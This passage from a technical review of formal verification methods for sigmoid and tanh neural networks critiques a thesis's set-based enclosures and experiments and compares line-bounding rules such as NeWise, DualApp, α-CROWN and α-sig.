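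The usual remedy is outward rounding, in which interval arithmetic rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025, *No Soundness in the Real World*). For a bounding line, only the intercept needs to be rounded this way, because the verifier can calculate a valid intercept for the slope it has stored, even if that slope is slightly wrong. The verifier must also round outward when it carries the bounds through later layers, where it adds many products of weights and limits.

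Outward rounding accounts for rounding errors in the verifier's own calculations. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) distinguishes these errors from those that occur when the network runs. It describes a certifier that avoids rounding in its own calculations by using exact fractions, but some of the quantities it needs are then too slow to compute for large networks. Exact fractions also don't account for rounding in the network, because the verifier still analyses an idealised network that never rounds.

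The difference can be large in principle. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ evaluates to 0, while double precision gives the correct answer, 1. The order of additions also affects the result, and parallel hardware can change that order from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues prove that a correct bound on the idealised network may not contain the deployed network's output, and they built networks for which every verifier they tested failed in this way.

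Some verifiers account for the network's rounding. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* mentions one approach, which is to translate the network into a C program and pass it to a program verifier that models floating-point arithmetic. The C program fixes the order of the additions, so the proof applies only if the deployed network uses the same order.

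## Carrying the enclosures through a network: growth, running time and measured volume

A verifier has to combine each neuron's valid enclosure with those of all the others. The Lisbon thesis does this by propagating a whole set of inputs through the network, layer by layer. Each neuron adds variables and equations to the description of the set, and the number added depends on the enclosure. The size of the description largely determines how long the later layers take.

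### Sets built from generators

A constrained zonotope is a set of the form

{Gξ + c : ‖ξ‖∞ ≤ 1, Aξ = b}.

The entries of the vector ξ are multipliers between −1 and 1. The columns of the matrix G are the generators, the vector c is the centre, and each row of Aξ = b is a constraint. For example, the points (ξ₁, ξ₂) with a third multiplier ξ₃ and the constraint ξ₁ + ξ₂ + ξ₃ = 0 form a square with two opposite corners cut off, because ξ₁ + ξ₂ = −ξ₃ must also lie between −1 and 1. This set has one constraint and three generators, the third of which is a column of zeros.

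Constrained convex generators replace the cube of multipliers with a product of convex sets:

{Gξ + c : Aξ = b, ξ ∈ C₁ × … × Cₚ}.

In *Roundabout Constrained Convex Generators*, Xie, Diaconescu and colleagues (2025) divide the multipliers into groups and require each group to have length at most 1 in a norm chosen for that group. The maximum norm gives a cube and the Euclidean norm gives a disc or ball. If (ξ₁, ξ₂) must lie in the unit disc and ξ₃ in [−1, 1], the same constraint as before gives a disc with two slices removed.

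As with star sets, applying a layer's weights and biases changes only the centre and the generators, so the description doesn't grow. It does grow when two sets are added, meaning every point of one plus every point of the other, because the result keeps the generators and constraints of both. Intersecting two sets does the same and adds one constraint for each coordinate on which they must agree.

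### From an inequality to an equation

Neither definition has a place for an inequality such as y ≤ ax + b, so the verifier has to rewrite it as an equation. For the sigmoid on [1, 3], the area-minimising upper line requires

0.8808 + 0.1050(x − 2) − y ≥ 0.

With x between 1 and 3 and y between 0.7311 and 0.9526, the left-hand side is at most 0.2547, a value it reaches at x = 3 and y = 0.7311. The inequality is therefore equivalent to

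0.8808 + 0.1050(x − 2) − y = 0.1274(1 + s), with −1 ≤ s ≤ 1.

The new multiplier s is a slack variable. The point lies on the line at s = −1 and moves further below it as s increases. Each inequality therefore adds one generator and one constraint.

Xie and colleagues prove that this works for any constrained convex generator and any inequality hᵀx ≤ f. Their largest gap is

d = f − hᵀc + Σ |hᵀgⱼ|,

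where gⱼ are the generators. For a disc this overestimates the true gap, which does no harm. They also state that the intersection is empty only if d is negative, which is wrong. For the unit disc and the inequality x + y ≤ −1.9, d is 0.1, yet x + y never falls below −1.41 on the disc. An implementer shouldn't use the sign of d as a test for emptiness.

Underestimating the gap is dangerous, because the equation also prevents y from lying further from the line than the stated gap. The thesis makes this mistake for softplus. For the two lines read from an ellipse, Monteiro da Silva prints the gap at one end of the interval instead of the largest gap over the whole box. On [−2, 2] the two lines have slope 0.506, and the printed constants add the requirements

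y ≥ 0.127 + 0.506(x + 2) and y ≤ 2.127 + 0.506(x − 2).

The lower limit is about 0.025 above the upper limit everywhere, so no y satisfies both and the set is empty. An empty set lies inside every acceptable region, so a verifier built from these formulas would report any property as proved.

The thesis repeats the same constants for SiLU's two-line version. It also computes SiLU's output range from the function's values at the two endpoints, which on [−4, 4] excludes outputs near the function's minimum. These errors do not affect the measurements, because neither function appears in the thesis's experiments. The thesis's code may also differ from its printed formulas.

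### What one neuron adds

The thesis's method builds on Zhang and Xu's work on ReLU networks in *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes*. They enclose each ReLU in the usual triangle and introduce four generators and three constraints per neuron. One generator represents the output, written as y = uξ, and one constraint, with its own slack variable, keeps ξ from going negative. The other two constraints represent the sloping sides of the triangle. Monteiro da Silva saves one generator and one constraint by writing y = (u/2)(1 + ξ), which cannot be negative.

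In Zhang and Xu's method, a neuron adds to the set only if its pre-activation interval straddles zero. Sigmoid and tanh don't allow this exception, so every neuron adds to the set.

For a sigmoid neuron between two lines, the thesis adds one generator for the output, plus one slack variable and one constraint for each line. The output's generator also limits the output to the function's range on [l, u]. A third line, as in the softplus program, adds one more generator and one more constraint.

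The ellipse version grows faster because the thesis builds it from three separate sets:

1. The ellipse is a disc of multipliers, stretched and rotated, with two generators.
2. The region between the lines is a box for the neuron's input and output, cut by two inequalities. It has four generators and two constraints. Intersecting it with the ellipse gives six generators and four constraints, because both coordinates must agree.
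3. The current set of the network receives one new generator for the output. Intersecting it with the result of the second step adds two further constraints, one for the input and one for the output.

By this point, the neuron has added seven generators and six constraints. Much of this is duplication, because the input now has three descriptions, from the network, the box and the ellipse.

The verifier needs only the first of these. The ellipse around the sigmoid on [1, 3] consists of the points

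x = 1.976 + 1.156η₁, y = 0.852 + 0.127η₁ + 0.026η₂,

where (η₁, η₂) lies in the unit disc. The network's set already contains an expression for x, so one constraint can equate that expression with 1.976 + 1.156η₁. The formula for y then becomes the neuron's output. This takes two generators and one constraint, and the limits on x carry over from the existing set at no cost. Adding the output range brings the total to three and two, the same as for two lines.

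| Enclosure of one neuron | Generators added | Constraints added |
|---|---|---|
| Two parallel lines, as in a plain zonotope | 1 | 0 |
| Ellipse, written directly | 2 | 1 |
| Two lines and the output range | 3 | 2 |
| Ellipse and the output range, written directly | 3 | 2 |
| Three lines and the output range | 4 | 3 |
| Ellipse and chord, from three sets | 6 | 5 |
| Ellipse and two tangents, from three sets | 7 | 6 |

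The growth therefore comes from the construction, not from the ellipse. The first suggestion for future work in Monteiro da Silva's thesis is to manipulate the matrices directly instead of intersecting three sets.

### Finding the next interval

For a plain zonotope, the pre-activation interval of the next layer's neuron i runs from cᵢ − Σⱼ |Gᵢⱼ| to cᵢ + Σⱼ |Gᵢⱼ|, because each multiplier can independently take whichever sign lowers or raises coordinate i.

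Constraints make the multipliers depend on one another, so the formula no longer gives a coordinate's exact range. In the square with cut corners, it gives a maximum of 2 for ξ₁ + ξ₂, although the constraint limits the sum to 1. To find the exact range, the verifier has to maximise and minimise the coordinate over all multipliers that satisfy Aξ = b. This is a linear program for a constrained zonotope, and a second-order cone program when some multipliers are confined to discs.

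The thesis solves two such problems for every neuron, so a network with 40 neurons requires 80 for each pass. Each problem includes all the generators and constraints from the earlier layers. Monteiro da Silva modelled the problems in YALMIP, a MATLAB toolbox, and solved them with the commercial solvers Mosek or Gurobi. Verifiers based on back-substitution don't need a solver for this step.

The solver also affects soundness. If it stops slightly short of the maximum, the interval is too narrow and the enclosure fitted to it may miss part of the curve. A careful implementation uses the dual bound, which is an upper bound on the maximum.

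### A neural controller over six steps

The first experiment in the thesis repeatedly applies a network that controls a moving object. The state consists of a position and a velocity, and the control u is an acceleration:

position ← position + velocity + u/2, velocity ← velocity + u.

A final block limits u to [−1, 1]. Monteiro da Silva trained the network to imitate a conventional controller that plans ten steps ahead. The network has four layers of ten neurons, with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and ReLU activations in that order. The initial position lies in [3, 4] and the initial velocity in [0.5, 1.5]. The verifier encloses the reachable states over six steps.

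The table compares the two kinds of set after the sixth step. The volume is the set's area in the position-velocity plane. The times are for the whole six-step computation on a laptop, from 30 runs with constrained zonotopes and 50 with constrained convex generators.

| | Constrained zonotopes | Constrained convex generators |
|---|---|---|
| Time, seconds | 122.7 ± 16.1 | 554.5 ± 40.3 |
| Volume | 171.4 | 169.1 |
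| Generators | 7,831 | 16,571 |
| Constraints | 5,478 | 13,923 |

The curved sets took about 4.5 times as long and reduced the volume by 1.4%. Monteiro da Silva argues that even this small a reduction could decide whether a system near the edge of stability passes a test. That is possible, but the experiment does not include such a case.

Most of the final 16,571 generators for the curved sets come from repeated doubling. Forty neurons with seven generators each would add only 280 per step. The totals exactly fit a rule that starts with the two generators of the initial rectangle, then doubles the number and adds 261 at each step. The constraints start at zero, and each step doubles their number and adds 221.

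The doubling probably occurs because the verifier stores the state's generators twice. The network takes the state as its input, so the set of possible controls inherits all the state's generators. If the verifier then adds the set of states and the set of controls as though they were unrelated, it keeps both copies. Zhang and Xu warn against this sum because it also makes the result too large.

In a system with x ← x + u and the controller u = −x/2, each step halves x, so if x starts in [−1, 1], its true range after one step is [−0.5, 0.5]. Adding the ranges of x and u separately gives [−1.5, 1.5], because it allows the largest x to occur with the largest u. Zhang and Xu keep the multipliers shared, so if x = ξ and u = −ξ/2, their sum is ξ/2, which has the correct range and one generator. With sharing, the ellipse version would have ended with 1,568 generators and 1,326 constraints, even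 if each neuron added as many of them as in the thesis.

Of the 261 generators and 221 constraints added, the 20 sigmoid and tanh neurons account for 140 and 120, at seven and six each. That leaves about six generators and five constraints for each of the 20 ReLU neurons. A ReLU needs no ellipse, and the thesis's own zonotope formula encloses it with three generators and two constraints. The slower times are therefore partly due to inefficient treatment of the ReLU half of the network, which is unrelated to the curved enclosures.

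The matrix A has an entry for every pair of generator and constraint, so its storage grows with the product of their numbers. Stored in full, A contains about 43 million numbers for the final constrained zonotope and 231 million for the final curved set. In double precision, the second matrix would fill 1.8 of the laptop's 8 gigabytes. Most entries are zero, so storing only the nonzero entries would take much less space.

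The volumes are a weak measure of how well either method enclosed the network. The control is a single number, so a separately added control set contributes only a line segment from the lowest control value to the highest, which one generator can represent. After six steps, the same set would need no constraints and only eight generators, two from the initial rectangle and one from each step.

We can also calculate an area without analysing the network, by letting u take any value in [−1, 1] at every step, whatever the state. The reachable set is then a sum of eight known segments, with an area of exactly 189. The constrained zonotopes reduced this by 9% and the constrained convex generators by 11%. Since the limits on u alone give an area close to the final one, the experiment could hardly have shown a large difference between two ways of bounding a sigmoid.

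Monteiro da Silva concludes that the controller never brings the system to position 10 and velocity −5 at step six. This is correct, but it already follows from the limits on u. He also concludes that the closed-loop system is plausibly unstable, because the sets keep growing. A growing enclosure cannot establish this. With the controller u = −x/2, for example, the separate sum grows by half at each step although the state shrinks. The sampled points in the thesis also spread out over time, which is better evidence of instability, though they cover only six steps.

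### A classifier of handwritten digits

The second experiment uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels with values from 0 to 255. The network has 784 inputs, one for each pixel, followed by a layer of 100 tanh neurons and a softmax layer of 10 outputs. Monteiro da Silva trained it on 28,000 images, then replaced each test image with a set of images around it. The size of the set depends on a noise level n.

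The table gives the percentage of test images for which each method predicted the right digit. The network classified 95.83% of the images correctly without noise.

| Noise level n | Constrained zonotopes | Constrained convex generators |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 95.80 | 95.07 |
| 0.01 | 95.80 | 95.87 |
| 0.1 | 95.60 | 95.53 |
| 1 | 95.80 | 95.73 |
| 10 | 71.27 | 71.77 |

These percentages don't measure robustness. The thesis calculates bounds on each digit's probability but doesn't explain how it turns those bounds into a single prediction, and it doesn't count the images for which it has a proof. A method could predict the right digit at n = 1 and still fail to rule out the other nine.

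Except at n = 10, the curved sets also do worst at the smallest noise level, where the set is almost a single image and the prediction should match the network's own. This suggests a numerical problem with very small sets. One possible cause is the fixed semi-axes that the thesis substitutes when samples lie almost on a straight line.

On the classifier, constrained convex generators were faster than constrained zonotopes, averaging 10.37 seconds compared with 12.77. Ordinary evaluation in MATLAB took 7.32 seconds. The thesis does not state whether these times are for one image or the whole test set. Constrained convex generators were slower on the controller, and their ellipse enclosures still add more than twice as many generators per neuron on the classifier. However, the classifier has only one tanh layer and no repeated steps, so there are fewer later calculations for the extra generators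 to slow.

But the two methods received different inputs, at least as the thesis defines them. The input for constrained zonotopes is a cube, in which every pixel can change by up to n independently. The input for constrained convex generators is a ball of radius n, in which a single pixel can change by n only if all the others stay fixed. If all 784 pixels change by the same amount, each can change by at most n/28.

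The difference is large by the time it reaches the first layer. If a neuron has weights wⱼ, its pre-activation value can move away from the centre by

n·Σ |wⱼ| for the cube and n·√(Σ wⱼ²) for the ball.

The first distance is 28 times the second if all the weights have the same size, and about 22 times if they follow a normal distribution. On short intervals, the area enclosed around the curve shrinks with the cube of the interval's width, so an interval 22 times narrower has roughly a ten-thousandth of the area, whether the verifier uses lines or an ellipse. This alone could make the curved sets much smaller, and the ball could also explain the shorter running times.

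### The sampled overlap

The thesis's strongest claim for constrained convex generators comes from comparing the sets after the first layer of this classifier. Computing their volumes directly was infeasible, so Monteiro da Silva sampled points from the constrained zonotope and counted how many also lay in the curved set.

| Noise level n | Sampled points also in the curved set |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0083% |
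| 0.01 | 37.7% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% |
| 1 | 98.9% |
| 10 | 98.3% |

The sampling doesn't support reading the first figure as a ratio of sizes, as Monteiro da Silva does in concluding that the curved set is tiny by comparison at low noise. It picks random directions, finds the farthest point of the set in each direction, and then takes random points on the segments between pairs of these points. This favours corners and edges, which a rounded set cuts off.

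The size of the bias can be seen with a disc inscribed in a square, which covers 78.5% of the square's area. The farthest point of the square in a random direction is always a corner, and each corner is equally likely. In a quarter of the pairs both points are the same corner, and in half they are neighbouring corners, so the segment runs along a side. Nearly all the points from these pairs lie outside the disc. The remaining quarter of the pairs give diagonals, and about 83% of the points on those are inside. The procedure would therefore give an overlap of about 21% instead of 78.5%.

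Volume ratios also depend on the number of dimensions. The first layer has 100 outputs, so its set lies in 100-dimensional space. If one set is 9% narrower than another in every direction, its volume is 0.91¹⁰⁰ of the other's, or about 0.008%. Even if the sampled figure were a true volume ratio, it would be consistent with a modest improvement at each neuron.

The overlaps of 98% to 99.8% also don't show that the two sets have similar sizes, because the test measures only how much of the constrained zonotope lies inside the curved set. A curved set that contained the whole constrained zonotope and extended far beyond it would give 100%.

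The trend remains unexplained. The thesis attributes it to a disc fitting better on short intervals, but the ellipse and its tangents shrink together there, and the ellipse still covers about 85% of the area between the tangents. Monteiro da Silva also sampled the enclosures of a single tanh neuron and found overlaps of 38.3%, 55.1% and 70.5% at noise levels of 0.01, 1 and 10. The sampling bias can lower such figures, but the geometry doesn't explain why they would fall as the interval shrinks. The mismatch between cube and ball could explain a low overlap at low noise, but not the jump to 99.8% at n = 0.1, where the ball is still far smaller than the cube. Either the program differed from the printed definitions, or something else, such as the solver's tolerance, affected the results more than the shapes did.

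### What the experiments leave untested

Both experiments compare two kinds of set rather than two ways of choosing lines. In the zonotope runs, the sigmoid and tanh lines appear to be the parallel tangents read from the ellipse. The runs with curved sets used the ellipse together with the same kind of tangents. Neither network seems to use the area-minimising lines.

The only direct comparison of the two kinds of line is the thesis's claim of a two- to threefold time saving for softplus. The thesis gives no measurements to support this claim, and neither test network contains a softplus neuron. The claim also covers only the time to obtain the lines, while the controller's running time includes solving at least 480 further optimisation problems for the pre-activation intervals. The thesis does not measure whether the time saved is worth the extra slack that looser lines pass to later layers.

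A fair test would run the same network three times on the same input set, using one set representation such as constrained zonotopes: once with the area-minimising lines, once with the ellipse's tangents, and once with those tangents moved inwards until they touch the curve. All three runs would add the same number of generators and constraints, so any difference in the output set would come from the lines. A fourth run, with the ellipse written directly into the set, would measure the effect of the curved boundary.

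### Limiting the growth

Verifiers can limit the complexity of a set by order reduction, which replaces the set with a simpler one that contains it. The result remains sound but is usually looser. Zhang and Xu recommend existing reduction methods for constrained zonotopes when a network is deep. Such methods were still missing for constrained convex generators at the time of the thesis. Daniel Silvestre, one of its supervisors, noted this that year and used an approximation based on boundary points instead (Silvestre (2023), in *Exact Set-valued Estimation using Constrained Convex Generators for uncertain Linear Systems*).

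Two years later, Rego and Silvestre (2025) presented a dedicated method in *A Novel and Efficient Order Reduction for Both Constrained Convex Generators*. It replaces parts of a set's description with ellipsoids, the higher-dimensional counterparts of ellipses. They report that it performs about as well as existing reductions for constrained zonotopes, and in some cases better. They apply it to state estimation, where a program tracks the possible states of a physical system and must finish each reduction before the next measurement arrives. The method looks applicable to the thesis's controller, where the set also grows at every step, but sharing the state's generators would be the first thing to fix.

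Curved sets have a clearer advantage when the problem's limits are curved. In *Robust Controllable Set Computation using Constrained Convex Generators*, Silvestre and Vinod (2026) compute the states from which a vehicle can reach a goal despite disturbances. The limits on its acceleration and on the disturbances are balls, which constrained convex generators represent exactly. The table compares the largest set in a 20-step calculation and the average time per step.

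| | Constrained zonotopes | Constrained convex generators |
|---|---|---|
| Generators | 202 | 126 |
| Constraints | 160 | 84 |
| Numbers stored | 33,292 | 11,186 |
| Time, seconds | 0.0013 | 11.05 |

Here the curved sets are more accurate and take less storage, whereas they took more storage in the thesis. The curve of an activation function has no such exact representation. Their running time is still a serious drawback. Silvestre and Vinod attribute it mainly to one operation, a kind of set subtraction, for which constrained zonotopes have a formula but curved sets require solving many small optimisation problems. Carrying a set forward through a network does not use that operation, so the 8,500-fold difference in running time doesn't apply to verification.

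Another line of work uses the extra variables to cut the curve into pieces. A hybrid zonotope adds multipliers that can only be −1 or 1, so it can represent a union of flat-sided sets. Zhang, Zhang and Xu, in *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems*, use this to enclose tanh more tightly than any single convex set can. Their more compact version surrounds the pieces with a band of constant height. With N breakpoints along the curve, it needs 2N + 2 ordinary generators, N − 1 two-valued ones and N + 4 constraints. The other version fits separate upper and lower bounds to each piece, which is usually more accurate, and needs 4N − 4 ordinary generators and 2N constraints.

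For four pieces, the compact version has 12 ordinary generators, four two-valued ones and nine constraints. That is not far above the seven generators and six constraints that the thesis uses for one ellipse and two redundant tangents. However, finding an interval over a hybrid zonotope requires solving a mixed-integer program, whose worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of two-valued multipliers. A layer of 100 tanh neurons would have 400 such multipliers.

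## Whether the smallest area at each neuron gives the tightest output

The lines with the least area don't always give the tightest output, even for a single neuron. Suppose a network computes y = tanh(x) − 0.2x for x in [0, 2]. The −0.2x term could come from a ReLU neuron that receives the same input, since ReLU is linear on this interval. The least-area upper line for tanh is the tangent at the midpoint, 0.762 + 0.420(x − 1). Subtracting 0.2x leaves a line with slope 0.220, which is highest at x = 2 and gives y ≤ 0.782.

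The tangent with slope 0.2 gives a tighter bound on y. It touches tanh at x = 1.444, and the line is 0.606 + 0.2x. Subtracting 0.2x leaves the constant 0.606, the exact maximum of y. But this line leaves 45% more area above the curve than the midpoint tangent does.

If the sign of the second term changes, a third line is best.

| Upper line for tanh on [0, 2] | Area above the curve | Bound on tanh(x) − 0.2x | Bound on tanh(x) + 0.2x |
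|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent at 1 | 0.198 | 0.782 | 1.582 |
| Tangent at 1.444 | 0.286 | 0.606 | 1.406 |
| Tangent at 2 | 0.462 | 0.823 | 1.364 |
| True maximum | | 0.606 | 1.364 |

The best line therefore depends on what the network does with the neuron's output, which the area rule ignores.

### Where the line should touch

The area rule chooses the line that is lowest at the midpoint of the interval, but a tight bound on the output needs a line that is low where the output is largest. In the two examples above, the output is largest at x = 1.444 and x = 2.

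For a network with one hidden layer, the best possible pair of lines for each neuron can be found from the convex and concave envelopes of its activation function. Replacing each activation function that has a positive output weight with its concave envelope, and each one that has a negative weight with its convex envelope, gives a concave upper bound on the output. This bound reaches its maximum at some input x*. No lines can give an upper bound below that maximum, because every valid line lies on or outside its envelope. Lines can achieve the maximum if each one touches its envelope at the value its neuron receives from x*, and the slopes are chosen so that the combined linear bound also peaks at x*.

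For the two-neuron network y = σ(2x) − σ(x + 1) with x in [−1, 1], the least-area lines give y ≤ 0.056, which is too loose to prove y ≤ 0.05. The same number of lines can prove it if they are chosen to be tight where y is largest. The maximum is at x = 1, where the first neuron's input z₁ is 2, so its upper line should be the tangent there, 0.881 + 0.105(z₁ − 2). With the chord as the second neuron's lower line, the bound becomes y ≤ 0.0196(x − 1), which is at most 0, the exact maximum of y.

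### Back-substitution

CROWN and DeepPoly find output bounds by back-substitution. Choi, Ivashchenko and colleagues, in *Reachability Analysis of Sigmoidal Neural Networks*, demonstrate it on a small tanh network. The inputs x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], and the network computes

z₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂, z₂ = −0.1x₁ + 0.4x₂ and y = 0.3 tanh(z₁) − 0.4 tanh(z₂).

The pre-activation intervals are [−1, 1] and [−0.5, 0.5]. Choi and colleagues use DeepPoly's rule for intervals that contain zero, which draws two parallel lines whose slope is the smaller of the curve's slopes at the endpoints. The two lines needed for an upper bound on y are

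tanh(z₁) ≤ 0.420z₁ + 0.342 and tanh(z₂) ≥ 0.786z₂ − 0.069.

The first neuron needs its upper line because its weight, 0.3, is positive. The second needs its lower line because its weight is negative. Substituting them gives

y ≤ 0.126z₁ − 0.315z₂ + 0.130.

The verifier then replaces z₁ and z₂ by their expressions in the inputs:

y ≤ 0.057x₁ − 0.025x₂ + 0.130.

The right-hand side is largest at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, where it is 0.212. In a deeper network, x₁ and x₂ would be outputs of earlier neurons, and the verifier would check the signs of their coefficients and substitute again. Each step is a matrix multiplication. Kern and colleagues note that the running time grows with the square of the number of layers, because the pre-activation intervals require a separate pass from every layer.

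The choice of lines makes a large difference to the bound on y.

| Enclosure of each tanh neuron | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|
| Output range only | 0.413 |
| Two parallel lines (DeepPoly's rule) | 0.212 |
| Two least-area lines | 0.152 |
| Four lines, with a linear program | 0.147 |
| Two lines chosen for this output | 0.128 |
| True maximum | 0.122 |

Choi and colleagues' four-line version adds a steeper line above and below each curve. Two least-area lines give an output bound almost as tight without a linear program, and two lines chosen for the output give a tighter one. In the best pair, the first neuron's upper line is the tangent at z₁ = 0.708, with slope 0.628, and the second neuron's lower line is still the least-area one. These slopes make the coefficient of x₂ in the final bound zero, just as the slopes cancelled in tanh(x) − 0.2x.

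Back-substitution works best with two lines per neuron, one lower and one upper, because it can replace an activation only with a linear expression. If a neuron has two upper lines, their minimum is the tightest bound, but it is not linear, so the verifier has to use one of the lines or a weighted average of them. The extra line helps only if the verifier has a good way to make that choice.

An ellipse has the same problem, because the verifier must choose one of its tangents. For tanh(x) − 0.2x on [0, 2], the ellipse's best tangent is the upper one with slope 0.2, which gives a bound of 0.735. This is tighter than the 0.782 from the curve's tangent at the midpoint, but much looser than the 0.606 from the curve's tangent with slope 0.2. Limiting tanh to its output range would lower the 0.735 and 0.782 bounds to about 0.67, but back-substitution can't use that limit together with a sloping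 line. A verifier that can choose slopes to suit the output has little reason to fit an ellipse first.

### Rules that anticipate the worst case

In 2022, two papers proposed rules for S-shaped functions that try to anticipate the worst case without searching for it. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, begin with a network for which the least-area lines fail. Its two inputs lie in [−1, 1], and the difference between its two output scores is

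y = 7σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(x₁ − x₂).

The network's classification is robust if y is always positive. The true minimum of y is 0.334, at x₁ = x₂ = −1. The lower bounds below come from recomputing the example without rounding the lines. The paper gives −0.079 and 0.177 for the first two.

| Lines around the two sigmoids | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|
| Least-area lines for both | −0.075 |
| Endpoint tangents for both | 0.164 |
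| Endpoint tangent for the first, least-area line for the second | 0.307 |

The endpoint tangents enclose about six times as much area as the least-area lines, yet they prove the property. In the worst case, the first sigmoid's input is −2, the left end of its interval. The tangent is exact there, while the least-area line is 0.055 too low, and the weight of 7 multiplies this error to 0.38. The second sigmoid's input is 0, the midpoint of its interval, so the least-area line is the best choice there.

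NeWise, a program by Zhang and colleagues, always picks the least-area lines for which the upper line meets the curve at the right endpoint and the lower line meets it at the left endpoint. They prove that this rule gives the tightest possible range for each output score if all weights after the first layer are non-negative and the first-layer weights from each input share a sign. Under these conditions, all the first-layer neurons reach their largest values at one corner of the input region, where the upper lines are exact, and their smallest values at the opposite corner, where the lower lines are exact.

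The guarantee is of limited use in classification. Zhang and colleagues prove robustness by comparing the lowest possible value of the correct score with the highest possible value of each other score. Bounding the difference between two scores directly usually gives a tighter result, because both scores depend on the same input. But the difference can have negative coefficients even if every weight in the network is non-negative, and the endpoint rule is then not guaranteed to be best.

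The experiments measured the certified radius, the largest change to an image's pixels for which the verifier could prove that the label stays the same. On 22 sigmoid networks with non-negative weights, NeWise's average radius was 2.6% to 60.6% larger than that of VeriNet's least-area rule. The 251.28% figure in the paper's abstract is an increase in the standard deviation of the radii across images, so it does not measure how much tighter the bounds were.

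On networks with weights of both signs, the better rule depended on the architecture. NeWise's average radius was larger than VeriNet's on all 11 convolutional networks, by 0.6% to 35%, but smaller on all nine fully connected ones, by 7% to 12%. Both rules use simple formulas and take about the same time per neuron, so neither gets its larger radii by taking more time. A verifier could run both and keep the tighter result in about twice the time.

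*DualApp* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) addresses a different cause of slack. The pre-activation intervals a verifier computes are usually wider than the true ones, so a line fitted to the computed interval may be loose on the part the network actually reaches. DualApp runs 1,000 sampled inputs through the network and records the range of values at each neuron. It then draws a tangent at the end of this sampled range, provided the line is valid on the whole computed interval.

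For example, suppose the computed interval for a sigmoid is [−2, 2] but the samples reach only [−1, 1]. The tangent at 1 is exact there, and at −2 it equals 0.141, above the sigmoid's 0.119, so it is a valid upper line on the full interval. The tangent at 2 is also valid, but at 1 it is 0.045 too high. The samples only guide the choice of line, so samples that miss an extreme value can make the bound looser but never unsound.

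On 17 sigmoid networks, DualApp's average certified radius was between 0.5% and 29.4% larger than VeriNet's, with a median gain of 5%. On the eight tanh networks in the main comparison, the gain was at most 3.3%. DualApp took roughly 3 to 42 times as long as the other methods on the sigmoid networks. A median gain of 5% is modest for that much extra time, though Wu and colleagues say the extra time can be ignored. The comparison also doesn't show whether a verifier could have gained more by spending the same time searching directly for better slopes.

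### Tuning the lines for the output

α-CROWN and its successors treat the lines as adjustable. They run back-substitution, calculate how the output bound would change if each line changed slightly, move all the lines in the direction that improves the bound, and repeat. For a ReLU whose interval contains zero, the adjustable part is the slope of the lower line, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For other functions, the verifier needs a formula or procedure that gives a valid intercept for every slope, such as the shifting method in SLiR. Every intermediate choice is then sound, and the verifier can stop at any time.

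With one hidden layer, this search cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. As in SLiR's search for the least area, the lowest valid intercept is a convex function of the slope. The output bound adds such terms and takes a maximum over the inputs, so it is also convex. In deeper networks, the bound multiplies slopes from different layers, and the earlier lines also determine the later pre-activation intervals. The problem is then not convex, and gradient descent may miss the best lines.

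Lines tuned for one property may also give loose bounds for another. When SLiR checks several properties together, Kern and colleagues minimise the sum of the bounds. For the two outputs tanh(x) − 0.2x and tanh(x) + 0.2x, the shared line that minimises this sum has slope 0.2. It gives an exact upper bound for the first output but a bound of 1.406 for the second, whose maximum is 1.364. Tuning a separate line for each output would make both bounds exact but require another search.

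On the six-layer tanh network, SLiR took about 12 seconds per proof on average with the least-area lines, and about 950 seconds for each additional proof gained by tuning. Across their experiments, Kern and colleagues report verifying up to 7.8 times as many properties as existing methods, but that gain comes from better starting lines as well as tuning.

The same approach also requires less code. SLiR uses 154 lines for the activation functions that both programs support, while α-CROWN uses 1,340.

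### A formula for the sigmoid's tangents

Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, derive an explicit intercept for the sigmoid. An upper line with slope α touches the curve at

x = cosh⁻¹(1/(2α) − 1),

and its intercept is σ(x) − αx. Lower lines touch at −x. On [−2, 2], the upper line's slope can range from 0.105, where it touches the curve at the right endpoint, to 0.204, where it passes through the left endpoint. Their program, α-sig, follows the gradient of the output bound and returns any slope that leaves this range to the nearest limit.

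When the chord is the best upper line, there is nothing to tune. The paper's printed test for this case compares positions on the horizontal axis, and the condition can never hold on an interval of positive width. The test should compare the height of the tangent at the left endpoint with the height of the sigmoid.

Chevalier and colleagues compared α-sig with α-CROWN on random networks with four sigmoid layers. Each program took 300 tuning steps. For each network size, the table gives the range of results across five networks with progressively smaller weights. A positive change means α-sig's bound was tighter.

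| Neurons per layer | Change in bound | α-CROWN, seconds | α-sig, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −31.8% to +8.0% | 37.4 | 0.10 |
| 10 | −28.1% to +14.6% | 37.8 | 0.11 |
| 50 | −9.6% to +0.8% | 38.3 | 0.17 |
| 100 | −1.6% to +0.4% | 37.9 | 0.40 |
| 500 | +0.03% to +1.1% | 53.4 | 2.65 |
| 1,000 | +0.1% to +0.8% | 82.9 | 9.98 |

In a second experiment, the weights of all the networks came from the same distribution. α-sig's bounds were then 0.1% to 1.3% tighter on every network with at least 50 neurons per layer.

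The methods differ much more in time than in tightness, but part of the time difference probably comes from fixed overhead. α-CROWN took about 37 seconds whether a layer had five neurons or 100, so most of that time was probably overhead. With 1,000 neurons per layer, where the overhead matters less, α-sig was still about eight times faster.

α-sig also does less work. It computes the pre-activation intervals once, using plain interval arithmetic, and keeps them fixed while it tunes the lines. Chevalier and colleagues attribute its poorer results on small networks to these loose intervals. They propose combining α-CROWN's better intervals with α-sig's tangents, which would probably tighten the bounds but give up some of the speed. Since the networks had random weights and the task was to bound the sum of the outputs, the experiment doesn't show how many more properties of trained networks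 α-sig would prove.

### Searching without gradients

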